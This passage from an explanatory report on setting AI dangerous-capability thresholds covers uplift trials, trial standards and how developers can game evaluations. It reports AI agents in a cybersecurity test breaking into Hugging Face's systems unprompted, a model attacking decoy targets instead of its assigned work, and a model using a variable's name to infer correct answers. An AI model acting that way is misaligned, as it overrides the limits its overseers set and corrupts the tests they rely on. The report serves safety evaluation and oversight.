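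When a model does all the work, *a* equals *m*, so uplift is *m* − *u*. A developer could then measure uplift without an assisted group, by running the model alone many times and recruiting people only to estimate *u*.

Models have not reached this point in biology. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, but still needed human input because of its limited judgement.

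A threshold based on how much a model helps people can miss harm that no user wanted. In a 2026 example from OpenAI, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No attacker had asked for help, so a developer could not have measured anyone's uplift. OpenAI now plans for two routes to severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Refusing harmful requests protects only against malicious users. Preventing unauthorised actions also requires safeguards during development, before the model has outside users.

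Unauthorised action depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. After the incident, OpenAI set up decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. Astra would rank as more dangerous under an absolute anchor, but this test suggests that it is less likely to attack on its own initiative. OpenAI warns, however, that a model with no failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

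Anthropic already applies its threshold for misaligned systems to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case for safety on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic now rates catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests have made the company less confident.

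Influence campaigns raise a different problem, because the people who matter most are the targets. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Comparing the model with human campaigners would require measuring its effect on real people.

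### Standards for trials with people

Human trials will remain necessary where the danger depends on what users can do, but researchers have only recently proposed common standards for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles.

| Principle | What researchers should establish | Example of a problem |
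|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The score measures the ability of interest | AI makes answers longer and more fluent, and graders reward that |
| Internal validity | Access to the AI caused the difference | People in the control group secretly use AI |
| External validity | The result applies to other people, tasks and settings | Participants know more about AI than the people of concern |
| Statistical conclusion validity | The data support the claimed effect | The trial has too few participants |
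| Transparency and repeatability | Others can check and repeat the work | The report omits the model version or the prompts |

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift will be lower than the true uplift. For example, if people succeed 10% of the time without a model and 35% of the time with it, the true uplift is 25 percentage points. If a fifth of the control group uses the model anyway, that group's success rate rises to 15% and the measured uplift falls to 20 points. The guidelines recommend monitoring whether participants follow the rules.

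They also recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial, so that an update doesn't change the treatment halfway through. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also means a long trial will end with an older model.

For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level has only about a 50% chance at the stricter one, and would need about 70% more participants to restore the 80% chance. The stricter level helps prevent false claims that AI has an effect, but for a developer deciding on safeguards, overlooking a real effect is usually worse.

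The guidelines reduce this problem by emphasising effect sizes and confidence intervals over a simple pass or fail. A developer could treat the danger as confirmed if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, and as ruled out for that model and those conditions if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer should keep any precautionary safeguards in place.

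### What a reluctant developer might do

A developer that would rather not cross a threshold can influence the result without falsifying anything. In an uplift trial, it could recruit people who gain little, give the control group better tools, keep safeguards on, or test so few people that no difference is significant. With an absolute anchor, it could recruit better experts, limit the model's computing budget, or count refusals as failures. Each choice can also have a legitimate reason, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the developer made it to avoid crossing the threshold.

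A benchmark leaves less room for such choices once its questions and human scores are fixed, but the developer still decides when to replace it. OpenAI is retiring one biology test partly because some versions of its model used a variable's name to work out how many answers were correct. That is a good reason, and OpenAI had been working on replacements before it tested Astra. Still, a developer that chooses a new pass mark after seeing its model's score could set it just above that score.

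Developers can also change the threshold. In late May 2026, Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" in its threshold for novel weapons. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold, although that one also required a more destructive weapon. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat better, and it restricted access to some of the model's biology skills anyway. But changing a threshold shortly before such a close decision makes it harder to persuade outsiders that the two were unrelated.

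If stronger safeguards apply only when a model crosses both thresholds, a reluctant developer can avoid them by weakening one test, whereas it would have to weaken both if crossing either threshold were enough.

Where the burden of proof falls may matter most. A developer benefits from never running a trial if safeguards apply only after the trial confirms danger, but it has a reason to test well if safeguards apply unless it can rule danger out. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach, but the incentive weakens once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic now writes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards already exist, and that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capabilities. This saves money but leaves fewer trials to check the cheap tests against.

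The Forum recommends separating the people who test a model from those who develop it and those who make the final decision. Developers can also write down their methods and scoring before testing begins. The Forum adds that doing so in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. A public record of any later changes would preserve most of the benefit.

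### Matching the anchor to the threat

The choice of anchor depends mainly on who would do the work and whether testers can safely run something close to the real task.

| Kind of threat | More informative anchor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novices making a known weapon | Relative uplift, preferably over a frozen baseline | Harm depends on what many people can do with the model, and written scores predict hands-on success poorly. High scores still justify precautionary safeguards until a trial reports. |
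| A skilled team making a novel weapon | Substitution for a specialist | A model can save the team a lot of time and still leave it without the scarce expertise it needs. |
| Skilled attackers using AI for cyberattacks | Relative uplift, including speed and scale | These people often succeed without AI, so a success rate alone would miss how much more they can do with it. |
| Cyberattacks that a model carries out alone | Absolute performance on specified targets | A trial with users would add little, and testers can run real attacks on isolated systems. |
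| Influence campaigns that a model runs | Absolute performance compared with human campaigners | The harm depends on the effect on real audiences, which simulated targets may not reproduce. |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Absolute performance, together with tests of how the model behaves | There is no assisted user, and the risk depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. |
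| Automated AI research | Absolute performance for replacing staff, and the rate of progress for acceleration | AI could greatly speed up research while people still do some essential part of it. |
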